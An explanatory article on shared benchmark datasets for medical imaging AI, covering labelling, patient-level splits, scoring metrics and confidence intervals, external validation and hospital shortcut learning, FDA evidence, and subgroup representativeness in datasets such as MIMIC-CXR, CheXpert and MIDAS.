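# Shared benchmark datasets for medical AI: governance, representative data and protected test sets

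## What is a shared clinical benchmark dataset, and how is an AI system tested on one?

A clinical benchmark dataset is a fixed, documented collection of patient cases, with an agreed correct answer for each case and set rules for scoring. Its purpose is to compare AI systems on the same cases, so that a difference in their scores cannot come from one developer having tested on easier patients. The dataset is shared when more than one group can test on it. Most such datasets hold medical images. Radiology has the greatest need for them because more than 200 commercial AI products were on sale for that specialty by early 2023.

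In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) define a radiology benchmark as a dataset with expert labels and cases that cover the whole spectrum of the disease, the diversity of the target population and the variety of equipment in use. Many collections that researchers treat as benchmarks don't meet this definition. Sourlos and colleagues cite MIMIC-CXR, a very large set of chest X-rays from a single Boston hospital, as an example of an unrepresentative dataset.

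For example, a model that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays produces a number between 0 and 1 for each image, and the software raises a flag when the number passes a chosen threshold. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the Society of Thoracic Radiology built a public dataset for this task, to be used in a 2018 competition.

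### From hospital images to a test set

The images came from an older public collection of about 112,000 frontal chest X-rays at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team took 30,000 of them, from 12,274 patients, and deliberately skewed the mix so that half had a label suggestive of pneumonia, a quarter were labelled as having no findings, and a quarter showed something else. This gives a system more disease cases to learn from but distorts some of the scores below. Sourlos and colleagues recommend a balanced mix for training, and the natural share of disease for testing how a system would do in practice.

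Before images leave a hospital, someone has to remove whatever identifies the patient. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done for 377,110 X-ray images. The team gave each patient a random number and shifted all of that patient's dates by the same amount, to around the twenty-second century, which hid the real dates but kept the order of the X-rays. Some machines print text onto the image itself, so software searched for this text and blacked out anything that looked like a name or a date. Two people then checked each of 6,900 images and found nothing identifying. In a sample of 2,238 written reports, the software missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, which the team deleted by hand.

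Each case then needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a widely used reporting guideline, prefer this term to "ground truth" because the accepted answer may itself be uncertain. Pneumonia, for example, can appear on an X-ray as an opacity, a patch of lung paler than its surroundings, but fluid or bleeding can look the same. Doctors confirm pneumonia with the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory tests. The radiologists who labelled the RSNA images had none of these and were told to judge how likely an opacity would be pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever. A model with a perfect score on this dataset therefore agrees with radiologists about suspicious patches, but it could still be wrong about who has pneumonia. Sourlos and colleagues prefer a biopsy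 to clinical observation when one exists, as it sometimes does for lung nodules, but they note that collections often lack biopsies.

Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions labelled the images. They first practised on the same 50 images and compared answers, which exposed some basic misunderstandings (a few had drawn one box around both lungs). A single reader then labelled most of the images. Three readers labelled a subset of 4,527, from which the test cases came, without seeing one another's marks, and the majority decided the category. A senior chest radiologist decided the 1,380 cases (30%) where there was no majority or where one reader had boxed an area that the other two had not. With that much disagreement among specialists, a score measures agreement with an answer reached by vote or adjudication, which is why Mincu and Roy (2022), in *Developing robust benchmarks for driving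 forward AI innovation in healthcare*, ask researchers to report how often their labellers agreed.

Dataset teams often reserve the expensive readings for the test cases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes this in CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, where software extracted the labels from radiology reports but radiologists labelled the 500 test studies. This practice can make the test labels differ systematically from the training labels. In the RSNA test cases, the team kept only the area where the readers' boxes overlapped, so the test boxes average 51,063 pixels, against 77,663 in the training data. A model that learned to reproduce the training boxes would therefore draw boxes too large for the test.

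Developers divide the cases into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the tuning set to choose between versions and fix the threshold, and measure the finished version on the test set. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning set a "validation set", but Tejani and colleagues discourage the name because doctors take validation to mean a check that the model is right. Mincu and Roy want the test set to stay locked until researchers compute the final results.

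A dataset has to be split into training and test sets by patient, not by image. One patient in the RSNA collection has 75 X-rays. If each image were assigned at random, with a 90% chance of going to training and a 10% chance of going to testing, the chance of all 75 landing in the same set would be about 1 in 2,700. The same ribs, heart outline and perhaps pacemaker would almost certainly appear in both sets, and the model could raise its score by recognising the patient. Tejani and colleagues therefore ask that no patient's images appear in more than one set. Counting images also exaggerates the size of a test, because 75 X-rays of one patient provide far less information than one X-ray from each of 75 patients.

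### Scoring the model

As an invented example, suppose the finished model analyzes one X-ray from each of 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia according to the reference standard.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises a flag | 85 | 180 | 265 |
| Model raises no flag | 15 | 720 | 735 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, here 85 of 265, or about 32%.

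That figure depends heavily on how common the disease is among the test patients. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were tested on 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without, it would flag 425 of the sick and 100 of the healthy, and 81% of its flags would be right. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, can also be misleading. It is 80.5% in the table, but a program that never flagged anyone would reach 90%.

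Sensitivity and specificity hold for one threshold only. Lower it, and the model might catch 95 of the 100 sick patients at the cost of 360 false alarms among the healthy; raise it, and it might catch 60 with only 45 false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal. The AUC is the area under that curve. Joining the three points here to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives four strips:

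0.05 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.725 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.975 ≈ 0.89

Each product is the width of a strip times its average height. A real calculation uses every score in the test set as a threshold, which makes the curve finer. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The clinic still has to pick a threshold, and two models with equal AUCs can perform differently at that threshold.

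All of these numbers come from one sample of patients, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers drew many test sets from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* patients, the simplest formula is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

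For sensitivity, *n* is the 100 patients with pneumonia, not all 1,000, so the interval is 85% ± 7 points, or 78% to 92%. Specificity is calculated from the other 900 patients, so its interval is narrower, at 77.4% to 82.6%. The width shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Another model with a sensitivity of 88% on these cases has caught three more patients, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

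The Wilson interval, another standard method, puts the same sensitivity between 76.7% and 90.7%. For the AUC, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw patients from the test set at random many times, with repeats allowed, recompute the AUC each time and take the middle 95% of the results. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 24 imaging tasks with 19 trained models per task group. The number of cases needed for a trustworthy interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the metric and the way of averaging. The paper also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI devices for approval. In academic research, however, over half of the papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing,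 gave no measure of uncertainty, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025).

### Shared, open and central

The terms "public" and "shared" don't specify whether anyone may download a dataset or whether its data are stored in one place, though people often use them as if they did.

The NIH chest X-rays behind the pneumonia dataset are shared, central and open, meaning that one host stores them and anybody can download them. MIMIC-CXR is also shared and central, but access is restricted. A researcher has to register, finish a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement, a contract that forbids passing the data on. The agreement also limits what researchers with access can publish. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* used MIMIC-CXR but had to replace its example images with similar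 ones from the NIH set. Data can also be shared without being stored centrally. In federated evaluation, each hospital keeps its own images, receives the model, runs it on them and returns only the scores.

Making a dataset public helps developers build AI systems but makes the dataset less reliable for testing them. Sourlos and colleagues warn that vendors may have used public images to build their products, in which case a test on those images would overstate performance. They suggest establishing a baseline on open data, then estimating true performance on a restricted dataset that was not used in development.

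One resource can supply both training and test data. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US repository that began with COVID-19 images in 2020, makes about 80% of its data open and sequesters about 20%, according to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023). The pneumonia model's developers could train on the open X-rays, and MIDRC could then draw a test set for their task from the sequestered ones without handing over the images. MIDRC too splits its data by patient, so if someone whose first X-ray went into the open part has another a year later, the new image goes there as well. The sequestered images can still serve as a shared benchmark because different developers can have their models scored on them.

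### What a benchmark has to come with

Images and labels alone do not make a benchmark. Sourlos and colleagues start from the specific use case and work through representative cases, labelling, metadata, sample size, metrics, access and upkeep. The RSNA now publishes standard description cards for datasets in a catalogue named ATLAS. For the pneumonia dataset, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, a card with the same title as the 2019 paper, record the purpose, version, contact person and known gaps. The parts fit together like this:

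| Part | What it has to settle | In the pneumonia dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The task, the patients and the clinical setting | Help with diagnosing pneumonia, especially where specialists are scarce |
| Inclusion criteria | Which cases enter, and in what proportions | 30,000 frontal X-rays, half with pneumonia-like labels |
| Labels | Who decided the answers, and how they resolved disputes | Three readers per test case, with a senior reader for disagreements |
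| Metadata | Facts about each case that allow separate results by group | Age, sex and direction of the X-ray beam |
| Scoring code | The exact metric and the program that computes it | Kaggle, a competition website, hosted the contest |
| Version | Which edition of the cases and labels a score refers to | Separate editions before and after the senior readers' decisions |
| Owner | Who answers questions, corrects errors and pays for upkeep | The two radiology societies, with a named contact |

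Mincu and Roy cite an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in popular machine-learning test sets are wrong, and correcting them can change which model scores highest. The version therefore matters, because scores based on different versions of the labels are not comparable. Having an owner to update the benchmark also matters because scanners and clinical practice change. Sourlos and colleagues warn that a benchmark may be out of date by the day of its release.

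Well-known datasets are often poorly documented. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four of them against 22 criteria and found that they met between 20% and 39%, with CheXpert the lowest. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from the paper's own proposed standard, which is newer than the datasets and gives points for things like a particular marker file. The lack of provenance information is harder to dismiss. The four datasets averaged 0.4 points out of 5 on the criteria covering who labelled each image, their qualifications, the tool they used, the date and who reviewed the label.

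## Why is testing on one hospital's own data not enough?

A test set from the hospital that supplied the training data can give a misleading score, even if developers lock it, document it well and split it correctly by patient. Testing this way, called internal validation, measures how well a model works on new patients who pass through the same scanners, wards and record systems. External validation uses patients from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. The gap between the two results is the main argument for benchmarks with patients from many hospitals.

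### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured that gap with 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained the same type of neural network on images from the NIH, on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and on both together. They reserved 20% of the patients from each hospital for testing, and kept 3,807 images from the Indiana University network only for external testing. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

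| Training data | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other hospital's patients. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own hospital, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the confidence interval for the NIH model runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough to include a sizeable fall.

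In the bottom row, the model trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two groups of patients who make up that set. The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well on the pooled set. On the published figures, about 91.5% of the pooled images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 79.8% of those without it come from the NIH. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, the probability that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which the rule ranks correctly, is 0.915 × 0.798 ≈ 0.73. In about a quarter of draws, both images come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time, which adds 0.13. The rule therefore has an AUC of about 0.86,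 and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A neural network can only use this rule if it can tell the hospitals apart from the image alone. Zech and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Removing the marker would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The other clues probably come from small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

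Within Mount Sinai, another network made no errors in separating portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A hospital that builds a model only for itself can therefore run into the same problem.

To test whether the pneumonia models used such clues, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. They varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

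This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though it doesn't explain the whole gap between the hospitals. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used, so some of the model's apparent failure may come from different definitions of pneumonia. The patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

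The study also found that adding hospitals to a shared benchmark's test set and reporting one AUC for all of them can inflate the score instead of correcting it. A multi-hospital benchmark therefore needs to report each hospital's results separately.

### How often scores fall elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested radiology algorithms on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those. External test sets were typically smaller, so chance will have moved some of these scores, but chance alone would have produced about as many rises as falls.

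None of the study features examined was associated with a larger drop in performance. If models of a certain type, or models trained on a certain amount of data, reliably lost a few points, a hospital could subtract those points from the internal score. Without such a pattern, it has to test the model.

Later work has mostly found that models perform worse on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review from October 2025, reported lower external results in all six studies, with drops ranging from trivial to serious. One model's accuracy slipped from 92.3% to 91.1% between hospitals. Another kept its sensitivity when researchers moved it to older trauma patients (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means five times as many false alarms among healthy patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for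 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across four public chest X-ray collections. For models trained on CheXpert, AUC was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 lower on some of the other collections.

Some models perform about as well or better on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, an April 2026 review of models for a cancer of the eye, covers three external tests. In one, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, and in the other two it barely changed. Results for Parkinson's disease are mixed. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one brain MRI model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, while a speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other recordings.

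Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model scores higher on external data, since the external cases may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into development. Published external tests probably also overrepresent successful models, because researchers with a strong model have more reason to seek an outside test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* raises this possibility for its own field, where only 18.8% of studies had done any external validation by the time of the 2026 review.

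### What the public record shows for authorised devices

Even AI devices authorised for sale often lack published evidence of testing at more than one site. The FDA publishes a summary of the testing for each AI device it authorises. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analysed the summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Companies had tested 126 of the devices, including all 54 high-risk ones, only on data collected in the past. For 93 devices, the summary reported no test at more than one site. Of the 41 summaries that gave the number of sites, four listed one and eight listed two.

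Researchers trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, each on X-rays from a different US hospital, and tested every model at all three. Accuracy dropped substantially when a model was tested at a hospital other than its own. On patients in Boston, the gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two trained elsewhere. A company that tested its model only at the hospital where it was trained would have missed both the drop in accuracy and the wider racial gap.

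Those figures are now out of date. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), Li, He and colleagues used a language model to read 1,227 FDA summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from about 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective testing, in which researchers collect new data for the evaluation, stayed near 10%. For Wu's 130 devices, the model agreed with human readers 86% of the time on whether testing covered several sites, which is good enough for a trend of this size. Some of the rise could still come from companies describing their tests more fully, since a public summary condenses a submission that often runs to hundreds of pages.

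*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 127 summaries gave the locations of the test sites, with a median of four sites. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median was 300 patients. If 30 of those 300 had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

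Evidence from Europe is similar. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, compared the published papers on commercial radiology products in two rounds, 2020 and 2023. The share of papers with data from several centres rose from 30% to 41%. The share with a prospective design went from 19% to 16%, a change that could be due to chance. A third of the 173 products had no peer-reviewed paper.

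### Two products, two private test sets

Shared benchmarks would also help buyers compare products, even if scores never fell between hospitals. Suppose one company reports an AUC of 0.93 for its pneumonia software and another reports 0.80, each on its own test data. A hospital can't conclude that the first product is better. In the Zech study, a single model scored from 0.733 to 0.931 depending on whose X-rays were in the test, so the two products could be identical.

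Buyers often don't have even these figures. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of these, 183 reported sensitivity and 82 an AUC, often without a clear description of the patients.

Common test cases also make a comparison more precise. In an invented example, one product detects pneumonia in 425 of 500 patients who have it (85%), and a second detects it in 440 of 500 (88%). If each company used its own 500 patients, the 3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.2 points, which is too wide to show which product is better. If both products were instead tested on the same 500 X-rays and disagreed on 25, with the second alone catching 20 and the first alone catching 5, the interval shrinks to about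 ±1.9 points, because the cases on which they agree no longer add noise. The second product is then better on these patients, though they may not resemble the buying hospital's patients.

### Research follows the data

Some critics of shared benchmarks also build them. Panch, Pollard and colleagues, who include people behind MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records, argue in *Yes, but will it work for my patients?* (2020) that a benchmark determines which problems researchers solve first, and for whom, because researchers work on whatever data they can get. Clinicians complain that data scientists choose problems based on the available data instead of clinical need. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 survey of failures in the field, supports this complaint, reporting that the availability of datasets often guides research on methods more than clinical relevance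 does. All three chest X-ray studies above, for example, used the NIH collection. The survey also reports that many claimed improvements are smaller than the error in measuring them.

Panch and colleagues want to improve benchmarks rather than abandon them. They want clinicians and health policy specialists to choose the questions before anyone gathers the data, and owners to publish improved versions as users discover where models fail. They accept that this costs more and takes longer, and that rare diseases and marginalised patients will remain hard to cover. The objection to existing benchmarks is serious, but it is a weak argument for private testing. A company that tests on one hospital's archive is also using whatever data it could get, and nobody outside can see what is missing.

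### An average is not a forecast for one hospital

A hospital wants to know how well a model will work on its own patients next year, but a benchmark measures how well the model worked on patients elsewhere some years ago. The average score can also hide differences between hospitals, since 0.85 over ten hospitals could mean 0.85 at all of them, or 0.87 at nine and 0.67 at the one most like the hospital buying the model.

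A model can also become less accurate over time. Panch and colleagues cite a model that predicted sudden kidney failure in several hospitals for US veterans. Within a few years it was overestimating the risk, and the error kept growing. *From bedside to bench*, published in June 2026, argues that no tool can ever count as fully validated, because patients and care keep changing. One proposed response is recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review of AI for heart ultrasound, describes growing support for this approach.

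The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen without an outside check. This software searches health records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and more than half of US hospitals had it. According to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

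A single hospital may have too few positive cases to test a model reliably. If it checks 1,000 X-rays and 1% show pneumonia, as at Indiana, it has ten cases. A sensitivity measured on ten patients is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, so the hospital could mistake a bad model for a good one, or the reverse. Someone also has to establish the correct answers each time the test is run. Panch and colleagues think it more realistic for groups of hospitals to build local benchmarks together.

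How much testing a model needs depends on where it will be used. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, from September 2026, distinguishes tools that a hospital builds for itself from tools meant for other hospitals. An in-house tool may need tests only on that hospital's later patients, followed by a silent trial in which the model makes predictions that don't influence care. A tool meant for other hospitals needs testing across them. For commercial products, it probably makes sense to use a shared benchmark first, to weed out weak models on a large number of cases, and then check locally for gross failures. A benchmark would be much more useful for the first step if it published the spread between hospitals, and the worst result as well as the average.

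### A good score and a healthier patient

Some shortcuts exist in every hospital, so testing at more sites will not expose them. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A model might learn to find the tube, and could then score well at every hospital yet miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not been treated. A benchmark can catch this only if its owners record which patients have tubes and report results separately for those without them.

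Even a model that finds the disease itself may not help anyone. The doctor may ignore the flag, the treatment may not change, or the disease may be one that would never have caused harm. Antonissen and colleagues sort the evidence on a six-level scale. Level 2 is the accuracy of the software alone, and most benchmarks go no further. The higher levels cover whether radiologists diagnose better with the software (3), whether treatment changes (4), whether patients live longer or better (5) and whether the cost is justified (6). About 24% of the papers in their 2023 round reached level 3 or higher, roughly the same share as in 2020.

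Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of these had been studied for outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The search relied on public registries and links in FDA documents, so it will have missed some studies, but even if it missed many, most devices would still have none.

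Breast screening is the main exception. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These later cancers matter because finding more tumours at screening helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. A benchmark of stored mammograms could have measured the software's accuracy, but not how radiologists would use it or what would happen to the women afterwards.

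Trials of this size are slow, however, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a company may have replaced its software by the time the results arrive. A shared benchmark could help by testing the old and new versions on the same sequestered cases. If the new version misses more cancers, there is little reason to assume that the trial's result still applies to it.

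## Does the benchmark represent the patients the system will serve?

A benchmark can draw on many hospitals and still leave out many of the patients a system will serve. Calling a dataset "representative" means little until someone names the target population. Regulators usually ask for something close to this already, since a company applying for approval of a device has to state its intended use population, the people the device is for. Take software that looks for pneumonia in adults at emergency departments. A benchmark represents that population if its patients have roughly the same mix of ages, illnesses and severity as the adults who arrive at those departments, so it doesn't need to include children.

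*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a dataset can fail to represent a group. It may include too few members of the group, or the members it includes may differ from the group in the real world. Diversity does not fix either problem. For example, a dataset with ten patients from each of 50 countries would be very diverse, but ten patients are too few to represent a country's patients or to measure much about them.

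A representative dataset can also include too few patients from a small group to measure a system's performance for them precisely. Suppose a minority makes up 3% of the target population, and 5% of people have the disease. A random sample of 10,000 people would contain about 300 members of the minority, 15 of them with the disease. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 15 patients is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

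### How many patients a subgroup needs

The interval formula for a proportion also gives the number of patients needed for a chosen margin of error *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. All 384 must belong to the subgroup and have the disease. If the subgroup is 3% of patients, random sampling has to find 384 / 0.03 = 12,800 people with the disease to get them. If the disease affects 5% of people, that takes 12,800 / 0.05 = 256,000 people. A looser margin is much cheaper:

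| Margin of error | Subgroup patients with the disease | All patients with the disease | People to sample at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 384 | 12,800 | 256,000 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 4,600 | 92,000 |
| ±10 points | 35 | 1,150 | 23,000 |

Comparing two groups is harder than measuring one. If a benchmark measures each group's sensitivity to within 3 points, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.2 points. False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases. A sample of 256,000 people would include about 7,300 members of the minority without the disease, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 0.7 points. Subgroup studies therefore tend to detect differences in false alarms more readily than differences in missed cases.

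The 384 also have to be different patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled the race labels of chest X-ray patients at random, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false alarm rates 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients, with all of their images, reduced this to the expected 5%.

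Nobody is likely to collect 256,000 carefully labelled X-rays to check one subgroup. Benchmark makers can oversample instead, which means including small groups, and patients with the disease, more often than they occur in the population. In an invented example, a benchmark contains 400 patients with the disease from the minority and 400 from the majority, and a model finds 75% of the cases in the minority and 90% in the majority. The margins are about 4 and 3 points. The pooled sensitivity of 82.5% is wrong for the population, however, because the minority supplies half of the test cases. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

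0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 75% ≈ 89.6%

Each group's weight in the overall sensitivity is its share of the people with the disease. If the disease were twice as common in the minority, the minority's weight would rise from 3% to 5.8%, and the overall sensitivity would be 89.1%. Benchmark makers therefore need to publish how they sampled and describe the target population, because nobody can work out the weights without that information.

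Reweighting makes the overall figure somewhat less precise. In the example, its margin of error is 2.9 points, against 2.1 for 800 patients with the disease drawn at random. But the random sample would include only about 24 minority patients, and the margin on the model's sensitivity for them would be 17 points. The loss of overall precision is worth accepting in a benchmark meant to find out which patients a model works poorly for.

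Weights can't correct for an unusual sample within a group. If all 400 minority patients came from one university hospital, their weighted results would still reflect only that hospital's patients. Splitting the data also can't add people who were never in it. MIDRC stratifies its split so that the open and sequestered parts have a similar mix of patients, but both lack anyone the contributing hospitals didn't see.

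### Who is missing from existing datasets

Most public datasets come from a few countries. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026), a paper from India about medical data in low- and middle-income countries, summarizes several reviews. In a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, the United States supplied 41% of the datasets. A 2023 review of 110 public MRI datasets found none from a low- or middle-income country. A review of eye imaging found 94 open datasets covering 122,364 patients, most of them from Asia, North America and Europe.

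It is often impossible to tell who is in a dataset. The same paper cites a review that found major gaps in the documentation of more than 75% of the most reused COVID-19 datasets. In FDA summaries of AI devices, 3.6% gave patients' race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic information. Alderman and colleagues cite reviews of eye, skin cancer, COVID-19, mammography and clinical text datasets that found the same two problems: the data come from few countries, and details such as ethnicity are poorly recorded.

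Of the six public chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both from US hospitals, release patients' race. The largest of the study's three skin collections allowed comparisons by age and sex but not by skin type. The other two supplied 5,000 test images labelled by skin type, of which 689 (14%) showed one of the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list two existing collections of CT scans for pancreatic cancer. One gives no age, sex or race. The other gives no race, and is missing sex for 12% of its 2,238 scans.

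People are missing from benchmarks for different reasons, and collecting more data from the same hospitals will fix only some of these gaps. Hospital records leave out people who can't reach or afford a hospital, and poorer health systems may not have the money or equipment to build datasets at all. Other patients are in the data, but their group can't be identified because staff recorded their ethnicity as unknown or the dataset's makers merged small groups into "other". Some makers delete patients who don't fit their categories, such as people recorded as neither male nor female.

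India is trying to fill some of the gap with its own data. The Medical Imaging Datasets for India programme (MIDAS) is a joint project of the Indian Council of Medical Research, the Indian Institute of Science and the technology park ARTPARK. It scores each dataset from 0 to 100 on representativeness, documentation, technical quality and governance, then converts the score to a grade from Bronze to Diamond. An outside auditor checks each dataset before release. The first Gold dataset came in October 2024 and had 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. A second Gold dataset, of lesions in the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025. Both record age, gender and ethnicity.

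These datasets cover patients whom the older collections mostly leave out, but they are small. A group that made up 3% of the mouth images would have 30 images, including those without cancer. Patients at specialist cancer centres differ from people who would attend a village screening clinic, so the dataset may represent only the first group. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites 738 downloads in one month as a sign of early success. The downloads show that developers want such data, but not that models tested on it work better in India. A single grade for four qualities could hide a weak score for representativeness, so users would do better to look at that score separately.

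### What STANDING Together asks for

The most detailed guidance on these problems is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman and colleagues published after a two-year process. The team began in December 2021 with a systematic review and a survey of experts, from which they drafted 30 items. They then ran a Delphi study, in which a large group votes on proposals over several rounds, with revisions between rounds. The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106 and the third had 71. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham to revise the wording and vote again. An item needed at least 70% of the votes to stay. Participants at the meeting removed three of the 32 items they considered. Counting interviews, consultations and advisory groups, more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

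The online rounds were a weak filter, because an item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none was. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have accepted most items out of fatigue, and that confident speakers may have swayed the meeting. They also note that working in English and online will have excluded some people.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for the people who make datasets. They should explain in plain language where the data came from, why they chose that source and how they sampled it. They should list the groups in the dataset and any known to be missing, and say how many entries read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". They should explain who assigned the labels and identify possible sources of bias. The makers of the RSNA pneumonia dataset, for example, would have to state that ethnicity is missing and why.

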